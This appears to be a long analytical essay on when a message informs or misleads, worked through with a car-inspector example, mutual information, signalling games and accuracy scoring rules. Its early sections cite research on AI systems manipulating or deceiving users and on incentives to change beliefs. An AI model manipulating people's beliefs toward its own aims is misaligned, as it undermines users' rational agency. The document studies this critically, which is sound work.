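# Informing as the transmission of information about the world: when a message changes a belief legitimately

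## How one message can inform or mislead

People get much of their knowledge, and many of their false beliefs, from what others tell them. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to distinguish messages that inform the listener from those that only influence the listener in the way the sender wants.

A mechanic inspects a used car and tells the buyer that it is sound. Before the inspection, the buyer thought there was an even chance that it was. Now he thinks it probably is, and he buys it. He has learned something about the car if the mechanic reported what she found, but not if the seller paid her to say "sound" whatever she found, even though he hears the same word and becomes just as confident in both cases.

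The sequence of events is the same in both cases. The car is in some state (W), which the inspector observes before sending a message (M). The buyer then holds a belief (B), the probabilities he gives to "sound" and "defective". The inspector may also have an aim (G), something she wants the buyer to believe or do regardless of the truth.

Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems draw such chains as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows link facts, decisions and payoffs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) draws one for an AI weather reporter that answers questions from a sheet of measurements. An arrow from a measurement to the reporter's answer means only that the reporter can see the measurement when it answers. How it uses the measurement is its policy, and the diagram yields probabilities only once someone adds the policy.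 The car inspector's diagram therefore has an arrow from car to report even if she looks under the bonnet and then ignores what she saw, so the arrow doesn't show whether her report informs anyone. If she had no access to the car, direct or indirect, the arrow would be missing and she could not inform anyone about the car.

Adding the inspector's pay to the diagram does little to distinguish informing from misleading. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a rule under which a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action through that variable to the agent's payoff. Such a path runs from report to belief to pay whether the inspector earns a commission on each sale or a bonus whenever her customers turn out to have believed the truth. The bonus also requires an arrow from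 the car's condition to her pay, but a diagram with that arrow fits an inspector who earns more when her customers are wrong equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest political beliefs as an example of what they call delicate state, which is easy to harm on purpose and hard to write a good reward for. They propose training the agent so that it gets no reward through its effects on that state. This makes sense for a video recommender, which has work to do besides changing beliefs. But an inspector's whole job is to change what someone believes, so the same training would remove her reason to report honestly along with her reason to lie.

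The difference has to lie in how the message depends on the state. The honest inspector's report varies with the car and the bought inspector's does not. One proposal builds a general criterion on this:

*A message informs a listener to the extent that the change it makes in the listener's beliefs carries information about the true state of the world. If the beliefs would have changed in the same way whatever the state was, the message has not informed the listener, however confident the listener has become.*

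### Why a criterion is wanted

Much advice now comes from AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They write that experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. Manipulation influences people towards some goal without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments that leave people endorsing their new beliefs as their own. In practice, researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. Here, "legitimate influence" means changing people's beliefs in a way that gives them no ground for complaint, but what makes influence legitimate is itself disputed.

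Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure how far people's beliefs move. In one that Bengio and colleagues list, 2,190 people exchanged a few messages with an AI system about a conspiracy theory, and their belief in it fell by 16.5 percentage points. In another, 1,242 people answered trivia questions, and talking to an AI system shifted their beliefs about the right answer by 17 points, compared with 9 points for talking to another person. Bengio and colleagues call the first effect arguably beneficial, but a drop of the same size could have come from talking people out of a true belief. They say it is still poorly understood whether AI systems are equally good at instilling true and false beliefs. They also expect that measures against manipulation will probably curtail useful applications, including educational ones, as one would expect if those measures can't distinguish teaching from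 propaganda.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence for people to weigh. They define manipulation as bypassing or weakening people's capacity to reason, and treat deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, they measured the process by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and the outcome by changes in what participants believed and did. They called the outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative" because either manipulative or non-manipulative cues might have changed a participant's mind. The number of manipulative cues did not consistently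 predict how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed. Neither measure shows whether the new beliefs fit the facts.

*How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a list of forbidden behaviours would catch only extreme cases of manipulation. A well-meaning adviser who knows more than the listener will simplify, leave things out and stress whatever helps the listener follow, and a clever manipulator does the same. The only difference the post identifies is whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But it notes that an AI system rewarded for producing understanding is aiming at a particular state of mind in its listener, much as a manipulator would. One commenter asked whether a teacher who wants students to understand would then count as manipulating them. That seems an odd use of the word, and the exchange suggests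 that the intention to change someone's mind cannot be all that is wrong with manipulation.

### Measuring the information

The proposal requires a measure of how much information a belief carries about the state, and *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) provides the tools for one. Shannon wrote that what matters about a message to an engineer is that it is selected from a set of possible messages. He measured information with a logarithm, usually to base 2, in which case the unit is the bit. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and ten such switches store ten bits.

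*Entropy* is the uncertainty of a variable, in bits. For the state of the car,

H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

where the sum runs over the possible states and p(w) is the probability of each. If sound and defective cars are equally common, H(W) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If nine cars in ten were sound it would be only 0.47 bits, because a buyer could guess well without any inspector.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that learning another removes, on average:

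I(W;M) = H(W) − H(W|M),

where H(W|M) is the average entropy of the state that remains once the buyer has the message.

Suppose the inspector is right 90% of the time, with good cars and bad ones alike. Out of 100 cars, 50 are sound and she calls 45 of them sound; of the 50 defective ones, she wrongly calls 5 sound. She is therefore right in 45 of the 50 cases where she says "sound", and a buyer who hears the word should be 90% confident that the car is sound. Her report reduces the buyer's entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, describes the same arrangement as a faulty disk drive that transmits each bit correctly with probability 1 − f and wrongly with probability f; here f = 0.1. Errors in one report out of ten remove nearly half the information because the buyer does not know which reports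 are wrong, so every report is less informative. At 60% accuracy, each report would carry only 0.03 bits.

The bribed inspector always says "sound", so her customer's probability that the verdict is true should stay at 50%. Her report removes none of the customer's uncertainty, which means the mutual information between the report and the actual condition is 0 bits.

A third inspector always says the opposite of the truth. Anyone who knows her habit can work out the state of every car from her reports, so the mutual information is one bit, more than for the honest inspector.

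| Inspector | Says "sound" of a sound car | Says "sound" of a defective car | Chance the car is sound, given the report "sound" | I(W;M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Always says "sound" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always says the opposite | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

The last row is correct because mutual information does not take account of what words mean. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* warns readers not to confuse information in Shannon's sense with meaning. Mutual information depends on how reliably the reports differ when the cars differ, so swapping the labels "sound" and "defective" does not change it, even though a buyer who trusts the reversed inspector will be wrong about every car.

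The proposal concerns the change in the listener's belief, so strictly the relevant quantity is I(W;B). In this example, the buyer's belief depends on the car only through the report, so I(W;B) cannot exceed I(W;M). The two are equal if each possible report leaves him with a different belief. If he ignores the inspector, I(W;B) is zero, however accurate her reports are.

Two further measures bring in what the buyer actually believes, as opposed to what he ought to conclude. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average extra surprise, in bits, from using one probability distribution, q, when another, p, is correct:

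D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)].

The divergence between the buyer's probabilities and the correct ones is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. A buyer who thinks the bribed inspector is honest gives "sound" a probability of 90% when the correct figure is 50%, a divergence of 0.74 bits.

*Accuracy gain* is the average rise in the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true state:

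average of [log₂ B(w) − log₂ B₀(w)],

where w is the true state, B₀(w) the probability the listener gave it before the message and B(w) the probability afterwards. When the honest inspector is right, her customer goes from 50% to 90% on the truth and gains 0.85 bits. When she is wrong he drops to 10% and loses 2.32. She is right nine times in ten, so the average is a gain of 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information. A customer who trusts the bought inspector gains and loses exactly the same amounts, but now half the cars are defective and the average is a loss of 0.74 bits.

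One equation connects the three measures, for a listener who starts with the right odds:

accuracy gain = I(W;M) − average of D(p‖B),

where p stands for the probabilities that the message actually warrants. What a listener gains in accuracy is the information in the message less a penalty for misreading it. The honest inspector's customer pays no penalty. The bought inspector's trusting customer receives no information and pays 0.74 bits, and a customer who knew that the seller had paid her would stay at 50% and break even.

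All of these are averages over many cars. If a particular car happens to be sound, a bought report of "sound" brings a trusting buyer nearer the truth, and he ends up with the same belief an honest report would have given him. Under the proposal, we can fault the bought report only by considering what the inspector would have said about a defective car.

### Three families of view and two hard cases

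Accounts of informing and misleading fall into three broad families. On the information view, a message informs to the extent that the listener's change of belief carries information about the state of the world. On accuracy views, a message informs if it moves the listener's probabilities closer to the truth. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) quotes a definition of this kind from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a signal misinforms if it makes the actual state seem less probable or some other state seem more probable. Sender-based views judge a message by what the sender believes and wants. *Truth and Deception* (2026), which presents an economic model where senders lose utility by lying or deceiving, counts a message as deceptive when it induces beliefs that differ from the sender's own expectation of the state.

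Plain honesty and plain bribery do little to test these views against one another. Two other cases are harder.

A sender can also be honestly mistaken. Friedl and colleagues imagine that the wind gauge at their weather station jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather. Similarly, an inspector whose test equipment had jammed at "pass" would call every car sound and believe it each time. Her reports would match the bribed inspector's word for word and also carry 0 bits of information, even though she only wants to tell her customers the truth.

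In the other case, the sender says only true things but chooses which ones to say. For example, the inspector runs ten tests on the car, it fails three, and she tells the buyer only about the seven it passed. Everything she says is true, but he doesn't know she ran ten tests.

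## The view that informing means carrying information about the world

A driver who reads a petrol gauge learns how much fuel is left because the needle's position depends on the level in the tank. The gauge informs the driver even though it has no beliefs or desires. The information view applies the same account to people. An inspector informs a car buyer to the extent that the buyer's belief comes to depend on the car's condition, and the inspector's honesty matters because honest people's reports usually depend on the things they report on.

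### Gauges, signals and photographs

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the best-known version of this view. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) used Shannon's probabilities to explain what someone can learn from a particular signal, a question engineers can ignore. He held that a signal carries the information that a claim is true if the claim's probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A gauge reading carries the information that there is petrol left only if it leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The receiver's existing knowledge matters because it can be combined with the signal. For example, a chess player who already knows that a knight is on one of two squares can work out where it is by learning that it is not on one of them.

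Information in this sense is always true. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Information also exists whether or not anyone reads it, as with fingerprints on a gun or tracks in the snow. People gain knowledge when information causes their beliefs. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. A listener who hears that pattern and believes because of it that the friend has arrived knows it, but a listener who would have believed it on hearing any knock does not. A buyer who takes any inspection as a good sign is in the same position as the second listener, even if his inspector is excellent.

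Dretske had three reasons for demanding certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information, each 0.91 probable, without carrying the information that both were true. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies even if each copy met the threshold. And nobody knows that a ball is red just because it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones.

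In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes says the requirement is a mistake, though not one that ruins Dretske's project. The example of the car inspector supports his view. If she is right 90% of the time, by Dretske's standard she never gives anyone the information that a car is sound, even though her opinion is worth paying for. Dretske lets us ignore remote possibilities, such as a broken spring in a voltmeter, by treating them as fixed conditions of the channel, but one wrong verdict in ten is too many to count as remote.

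Mutual information has no threshold, and by this measure her verdicts carry 0.53 bits. If a clerk passes them on and gets one in ten backwards, the buyer hears the right verdict 82% of the time, and the information falls to 0.32 bits. Dretske wanted information to survive copying intact, but some loss at each step seems more realistic for what people tell one another.

*Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) uses a graded measure of this kind, which measures the information in a signal by how much its use changes probabilities. Skyrms works with a game introduced by the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. A sender observes which of several states holds and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. In the basic version, both players gain if the act suits the state. The signals mean nothing at first, but Skyrms shows that natural selection or simple trial-and-error learning can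 lead the players to use a different signal for each state. Neither player has to think about the other, and Skyrms applies the framework to monkeys, bees and bacteria.

The view is therefore useful when a sender's mind is hard to read or may not exist. The traditional definition of deception requires a deceiver who intentionally causes a false belief. Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that this excludes fireflies and butterflies, which evolved to mislead predators or prey without intending anything. We can likewise ask how answers from Friedl and colleagues' AI weather reporter vary with the measurements without first settling whether it believes those answers.

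Skyrms noticed that successful transmission depends on more than the quantity of information. Two players can settle into a pattern in which every signal identifies the state perfectly but the receiver always responds with the wrong act, as when a buyer trusts an inspector who always says the opposite of the truth. Skyrms finds it natural to say that such players have not transmitted the information successfully. When sender and receiver want the same thing, he counts transmission as perfect if the receiver acts as he would have after seeing the state himself.

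Two cases from Grice's *Meaning* (1957) help show when the sender's motives matter. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, Mr X will become suspicious whatever he thinks of the person's reasons for showing it, and he would have become just as suspicious if he had found it in his room by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he thinks the person who drew it meant to tell him something and was not just doodling. Grice used the contrast to separate natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, from meaning that works through the audience's recognition of a speaker's intention.

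The information view can use these cases too. The photograph is good evidence because it would have looked different if Mr Y had behaved himself. The drawing can be good evidence for the same reason, provided the person who made it would have drawn something else, or nothing, if nothing had happened. Mr X needs to think about that person's character only because the facts affect the drawing through it. Skyrms goes further and holds that all meaning is natural meaning and that conventions are themselves products of natural processes.

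Physical evidence has no special authority on this view. In another of Grice's examples, someone leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. If they would have planted it whether or not B was guilty, the handkerchief gives the detective no information about the murderer. Still, photographs often carry more information than statements do. Dretske compares telling someone that a cup has coffee in it with showing them a picture of the cup, which also reveals its shape and roughly how much coffee it holds. A speaker can convey one fact without the others more easily than a photographer can.

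### Dividing a message between the car and the inspector

A report depends on the person who makes it as well as on the car. The chain rule of information theory divides its information between them:

I(M;W,G) = I(M;W) + I(M;G|W).

The left side is the information the message carries about the state and the sender's aim together. I(M;W) is the information it carries about the state, and I(M;G|W) is the information it adds about the aim for someone who already knows the state.

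The following example, with invented inspectors, is derived from the rule. Half of all cars are sound. Half of all inspectors always report correctly, and the other half have taken bribes and always say "sound". A car's condition is unrelated to whether its inspector is honest, and the buyer can't tell which kind of inspector he has.

Three in four reports will be "sound", so the report's entropy is 0.81 bits. The car's condition and the inspector's aim together determine the report, so all 0.81 bits are about one or the other. If the car is sound, every inspector says so, and the report has no uncertainty. If it is defective, the report is equally likely to go either way, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. The average over both kinds of car is 0.50 bits. The car's condition does not explain these bits, so they are about the inspector's aim, and the other 0.31 bits are about the car.

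| Report | How often | Chance the car is sound | Chance the inspector took a bribe | Information about the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 75% | 67% | 67% | 0.08 bits |
| "Defective" | 25% | 0% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Average of both | | 50% | 50% | 0.31 bits |

The buyer gets the full 0.50 bits about the inspector only if he learns the car's actual condition. If a car she called sound turns out to be defective, he knows she took a bribe. If it is sound, the chance that she took one falls from 67% back to 50%, because an inspector would have called it sound whether or not she was bribed.

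A buyer who knew in advance which inspectors were honest would get an average of 0.50 bits about the car from each report instead of 0.31, even though an inspector's aim has nothing to do with the car's condition. So a listener can learn from a message without knowing what the sender wants, but he can often learn more if he does know.

Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank (2024), in *Attention to Entropic Communication*, show mathematically how a lie depends on the sender's aim. Alice knows something about a situation in which Bob will have to act, and Bob trusts her. Each of them has a utility function, which assigns a score to every combination of situation and action. If Alice is willing to lie, she works out which action of Bob's would suit her best. Bob will choose that action if he thinks that moving away from it in any direction would gain him nothing, so she tells him that the expected slope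 of his utility is zero at that point. She has to know what Bob wants, but not what he believed beforehand.

Enßlin and colleagues write that Alice's knowledge and her utility both "imprint" on the message. Bob may be able to work out some of her interests from it, and he can learn what she wants him to believe even when he knows the message is dishonest. But the action Alice prefers also depends on what she knows about the situation, so her lie changes when the situation changes.

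Deceptive reports can carry information about the world, which is awkward for the information view. Suppose an inspector steers each customer towards the most overpriced car on the lot. She has to know the cars well, and a rival who understood her scheme could use her recommendations to learn which cars to avoid. Her reports therefore carry plenty of information about the cars, and so do the beliefs of the customers she cheats. Measuring mutual information is a good way to detect a sender who ignores the facts, like the inspector who says "sound" every time, but a much worse way to detect a liar who pays close attention to them.

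### Why correlation is not enough

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning I(W;M) equals I(M;W), so it can't show whether the car affects the report or something else affects both.

Suppose half of all dealers are rich and look after their cars, and nine in ten of their cars are sound. The other half are poor, and only one in ten of their cars is sound. The rich dealers bribe an inspector to call all their cars sound. The poor dealers don't pay her, so she calls all their cars defective. She never examines a car, but she is right 90% of the time, and each report carries 0.53 bits of information about the car. By this measure she is as informative as the honest inspector who makes one mistake in ten.

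Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville (2020) found the same gap in Skyrms's measure in *Signals that Make a Difference*. They describe a simple organism that produces an internal signal, which switches a behaviour on or off, and an exact copy of that signal, which has no effect. Both carry 1 bit of information about the behaviour, so the measure doesn't distinguish the signal that controls the behaviour from the idle copy. In a more complicated version, the copy can affect the behaviour, but only when another cue from the environment allows it. Changing how often that cue occurs changes how often the copy can affect the behaviour, but the copy still carries 1 bit of information about it.

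Calcott and colleagues conclude that carrying information is different from information flow, and that measuring flow requires treating the network as causal. They still see a use for the older measure, because a predator that could observe the idle copy would predict the organism's behaviour as well as one that observed the working signal.

Their concern is how signals control acts, but the same repair works for how states control beliefs. Instead of taking the cars as they come, an experimenter sets the condition of each one, for example by tossing a coin and then repairing or sabotaging the car. The information is then

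Σ q(w) p(b|do(w)) log₂ [p(b|do(w)) / p(b)],

where the sum runs over states and beliefs, do(w) means that the experimenter has put the car into state w, q(w) is how often this happens, and p(b) is how often belief b results in the experiment as a whole. This is ordinary mutual information calculated from experimental data. In terms of the causal diagram, the experiment removes every arrow that leads into the state, including the one from the dealer's wealth to the car. The corrupt inspector calls a rich dealer's car sound even after the experimenter has sabotaged it, so her information falls to 0 bits. The honest inspector catches the sabotage nine times in ten and keeps her 0.53 bits.

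Dretske had already ruled out mere coincidence. The thermometer in his room carries information about the temperature there but not in someone else's room, even if both are at 72°F, because only a change in his own room would have changed the reading. But he accepts that a barometer carries information about the coming weather, since present conditions are a common cause of both the reading and the weather. If someone could intervene on tomorrow's weather, today's reading would not change, so under the repaired measure neither the barometer nor an honest weather forecaster gets any credit for predicting rain.

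We could avoid this problem by varying today's air pressure instead. The barometer does respond to that, and the listener can infer the rest. But the corrupt inspector also responds to something, the dealer's wealth, and a buyer could infer a lot about the car from it. Her case is different because the buyer thinks she is reporting on the car. To choose which state to vary, we need to know what the listener takes the message to be about, and we can't work that out from the probabilities alone.

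### Can the measure judge a single message?

Mutual information measures a reporting policy, averaged over the reports it might produce, but a buyer usually hears one report about one car. Dretske made a related complaint about Shannon's averages. We can average the amounts of information in the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married, but we can't average the contents of the two messages.

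Skyrms does have a score for a single signal. He divides the probability of a state after the signal by its probability before and takes the logarithm. Calcott and colleagues connect this to mutual information. Averaging the logarithms over the states, weighted by their probabilities after the signal, gives the information in that signal, and averaging over all the signals gives the mutual information. In the table above, "defective" carries 1 bit and "sound" carries 0.08 bits. Because "sound" is three times as common, the average is 0.31 bits.

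But even this score depends on what inspectors say about other cars, and on which inspectors we count. Among inspectors as a whole, the word "sound" raises the chance that the car is sound from 50% to 67%. From an inspector known to have taken a bribe, it leaves the chance at 50%. A buyer who can't tell the inspectors apart is right to use the higher figure, but only because other inspectors are honest. To judge whether the bribed inspector informed him, we should use her own policy, under which her report carried no information about the car.

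In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez is willing to give up scoring signals one at a time. Martínez argues that the sender and receiver jointly run a channel from states to acts, and that philosophers have paid too much attention to the separate signals that pass through it. The information in the whole channel limits how well the two can do. With three equally likely states and one right act for each, a receiver who hears nothing will be wrong two times in three. Never being wrong requires 1.58 bits, the full entropy of the states. Martínez also argues that some signals other theories classify as deceptive belong to channels that serve sender and receiver equally well.

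*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (Davis, 2021), a LessWrong post, accepts much of this but insists on distinguishing communication that reflects the facts a listener needs from communication that controls what the listener does. One commenter replied that deceivers depend on other people who use the same signals in a way that helps their listeners. That describes the bribed inspector well, and it suggests comparing a sender's policy with the policies of others who use the same words, rather than averaging over everyone, which would hide the difference.

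### Can a signal be false?

If a signal means only what its use makes probable, it is hard to see how anyone could use it to say something false. Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, imagines someone who says "dog" to a child while pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. The child could conclude that "dog" means dog and that the speaker lies a fifth of the time. The child could also conclude that the word means "dog with probability 0.8 and tree with probability 0.2", in which case the speaker never lies, or that it means "tree" and the speaker lies four times out of five. A theory based only on how signals change probabilities seems to imply the mixed meaning.

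Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that Skyrms's theory has this problem in general. Skyrms represents the content of a signal as a list that gives, for each state, the logarithm of the factor by which the signal changes that state's probability. For example, the list ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩ describes a signal that makes two states more likely and reduces the probability of the other two to zero. Skyrms reads this as the proposition that one of the two likelier states holds. That proposition would be false only if someone sent the signal in a state that it rules out. But Skyrms's probabilities are frequencies of actual use, so a signal rules out a state only if nobody ever sends it in that state, and the proposition can therefore never be false.

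Davis gives a numerical version of the standard example, which is about fireflies. A firefly is approaching a new part of the forest. The chance that a mate is there is 1/3, the chance that a predatory firefly of another species is there is 1/6, and otherwise there is nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes a mate certain. Then the predators evolve the same flash. A firefly that responds to a predator's flash in the old way lowers its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, although a predator is there.

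Over many generations, the prey may adapt to the new frequencies. After a flash, the chance of a mate is then 2/3 and the chance of a predator is 1/3. When a predator flashes, the prey's probability of a predator rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is in the right direction. The predators still eat fireflies, but on Skyrms's account the flash has come to mean "mate or predator", which is true every time. Davis quotes Fallis and Lewis as accepting that such a signal is neither misleading nor deceptive, although it seems deceptive.

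A defender of the information view could accept this as well. The fact that the bribed inspector's report did not depend on the car is enough to conclude that she failed to inform the buyer. But a buyer whose car has broken down will also want to say that she told him something false, and a theory under which her report can't be false leaves out much of what people mean by lying.

Birch's solution is that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry under better conditions. These conditions are a *separating equilibrium*, a stable pattern in which each state has its own signal. A signal's content is whatever it would indicate at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behavior.

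Birch tests this on a model of begging named after Philip Sidney, who is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier as he himself lay dying. The sender is either needy or healthy and may signal for water, and the receiver decides whether to give it. Under some costs and benefits, the population settles into a mixture in which needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do. On Skyrms's account, the signal has no propositional content in this mixture, because it rules out neither state. Birch looks for the smallest change in the costs and benefits that would produce a separating equilibrium, where senders signal in only one of the two states. With biologically plausible values, this is usually a change that leads only needy senders to signal. The signal then means that the sender is needy, and it is false when a healthy sender uses it.

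The same reasoning gives a sensible answer for the inspectors. If half of them are honest, the nearest pattern with a signal for each state is the one where the others become honest too. "Sound" therefore means sound, and a bribed inspector who says it of a defective car says something false. If every inspector took bribes, the reasoning would not settle what "sound" means. They could start using "defective" for either the defective cars or the sound ones, and either change would alter half of their reports, so neither pattern is nearer. Davis reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a lie to a hole, which needs material around it. Too much lying destroys the shared meanings that make a lie possible.

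Birch's account is harder to apply to fireflies. Predatory fireflies lose their meals if they reveal themselves, so their interests would have to change a lot to produce a separating equilibrium, and it is not obvious which such equilibrium would be nearest. Davis describes an alternative from Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who determine a signal's propositional meaning only from situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. A mate and the firefly approaching it both gain when the flash brings them together, so the flash means "mate", and the predator's flash is false.

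Birch admits that his account sometimes fails to pick out a nearest equilibrium. With 100 states and 99 signals, 98 signals might each indicate one state while the last covers the remaining two. That is nearly a perfect code, but it is hard to determine from his account what the signals mean. He also leaves open how to decide what counts as one state, which he calls the partition problem. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, the call is sometimes false, but if "large cat" is a single state, it may be true every time.

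The partition affects the amount of information as well as its content, as a calculation from Davis's firefly numbers shows. When only mates flash, the signal carries 0.92 bits about which of the three states holds. When every predator flashes too, it carries 1 bit, because a flash is now as likely as no flash. By that measure, the mimicry has made the signal slightly more informative. But if all that matters is whether there is a mate, the information has fallen by half, from 0.92 bits to 0.46.

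## Views that judge a message by how close it brings the listener to the truth

Accuracy views judge a message by whether it moves the listener's belief closer to the truth or further away. Suppose a buyer starts with even odds that a car is sound, an inspector's report moves him to 90%, and he buys the car, which turns out to be defective. The report moved him further from the truth. Accuracy views can judge this one report, which mutual information can't do, and the buyer cares more about it than about how the inspector's reports vary across the whole market.

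This standard also makes the verdict depend partly on luck. The bribed inspector counts as informing a trusting buyer whenever the car happens to be sound, and the honest inspector counts as misleading one customer in ten.

### What counts as moving away from the truth

Skyrms defines a signal as misinforming if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. With only two states, these conditions are equivalent, since one probability can't rise unless the other falls. With three or more, a signal can raise the probability of a non-actual state without lowering that of the actual one, and Fallis and Lewis show that the second condition then gives strange results.

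Their main example is a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a player turn one over. The player turns over the third cup and finds nothing, so her probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose the ball is under the first cup. Her probability that it is under the second has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so by Skyrms's definition seeing the empty cup has misinformed her. But she now knows one place where the ball isn't, and she has no more reason than before to prefer the second cup to the first. Ruling out a false possibility shifts its probability to the remaining ones, and with three or more states at least one of those is usually false too.

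Fallis and Lewis also show that two misleading steps can together improve the listener's beliefs. Suppose the first of three equally likely states is the true one. Evidence that raises the probability of the first two to 2/5 each and lowers the third to 1/5 misinforms by Skyrms's definition, because it makes the second state, which is false, more probable. If further evidence then raises the first to 1/2 and leaves the other two at 1/4 each, it also misinforms, because it makes the third state more probable. But the combined effect does not seem misleading, since the true state is now more probable than it was at the start and both false states are less probable.

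Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's idea that misleading someone means moving her probabilities away from the truth, but they measure the distance for the whole set of probabilities instead of checking each false state separately. They do not choose among the several measures of inaccuracy that philosophers have proposed. The player in the shell game has become more accurate by all of those measures.

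Some harder cases can also be judged without choosing a measure. Suppose a tip rules out the third cup but makes the first look much more likely than the second, so that the player moves to (7/9, 2/9, 0), and the ball is under the second. The probability of the truth has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9, but she has also correctly ruled out a cup. Fallis and Lewis compare both her starting and final positions with (2/3, 1/3, 0). That position is no better than her starting one, because the truth still has a probability of 1/3 and all the rest is now on one wrong cup. Her final position is worse than (2/3, 1/3, 0), because it moves probability from the truth to that same wrong cup, so the tip misled her.

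The repair has a drawback, which Fallis and Lewis accept. It implies that the predatory firefly's flash misleads nobody once its prey have adapted, because the flash then only rules out an empty forest. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a separate account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead.

### Choosing a measure of accuracy

Two measures of inaccuracy matter most here. The logarithmic rule sets the inaccuracy at −log₂ b, which depends only on the probability b that the listener gave to the true state. The Brier rule, the most popular among philosophers, adds up the squared errors, where the error is 1 − b for the true state and the probability given to it for each false state.

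The same change in belief can make someone more accurate by the logarithmic rule and less accurate by the Brier rule. In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis describe a detective with three suspects, Tom, Dick and Harry. Tom is guilty, but the detective's probabilities are (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). She then gets proof that Harry is innocent, which has no bearing on the other two, and moves to (1/4, 3/4, 0). Her inaccuracy falls from 2.81 bits to 2 by the logarithmic rule but rises from 1.10 to 1.13 by the Brier rule. If there were ten innocent suspects, and she thought each three times as likely as Tom to be guilty, her Brier inaccuracy would start at 1.03 and rise slightly with each one she cleared until the last, when it would drop to zero.

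Lewis and Fallis conclude that the Brier rule doesn't measure inaccuracy, because much scientific progress comes from eliminating false hypotheses. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) support this with cases from the history of science, including an experiment that counted against the theory that the liver continuously produces blood.

Others disagree. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls their conclusions somewhat hasty. Dunn, in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, argues that the detective is worse off because most of her false belief is now concentrated on one man. This argument has some merit. If she arrests anyone she thinks is more than 70% likely to be guilty, clearing Harry leads her to arrest Dick. But that shows that her next decision will be worse, and she might still have a better picture of the case than before.

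Dunn's other objection is that some false beliefs are nearer the truth than others. His example uses three abstract propositions, but a car works just as well. Suppose its engine, gearbox and brakes are all sound. A buyer is 80% sure that only the engine is faulty and 19% sure that the engine is fine but the gearbox and brakes are both faulty. The last 1% covers the truth and a couple of other possibilities. A mechanic tells him, correctly, that the engine is fine. The probability he gives to the truth rises fivefold, from about 0.3% to only 1.7%, which is a gain of 2.3 bits by the logarithmic rule. But he is now 95% sure that the car has two faults, and the average number of faulty parts he expects has risen from 1.2 to 1.9. Lewis and Fallis accept that nearness to the truth can outweigh accuracy in a case like this, but they regard it as a separate quantity.

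Roche and Shogenji's *Information and Inaccuracy* explains why the logarithmic rule has an advantage for comparing accuracy with information. They want a rule that gives forecasters no reason to misreport what they think. Scoring inaccuracy as 1 − b, where b is the probability given to the true state, would fail this test. A forecaster who is 80% sure of rain would expect an inaccuracy score of 0.32 if she said so, but only 0.20 if she claimed to be certain, so she would do better by exaggerating. A rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster always expects to do best by announcing her real probabilities. The Brier rule is strictly proper, but it also depends on how the forecaster spreads her probability over the false states. Among smooth rules that depend only on the probability of the true state, the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper one. It is also the rule that turns mutual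 information into a measure of accuracy.

### How much of the information becomes accuracy

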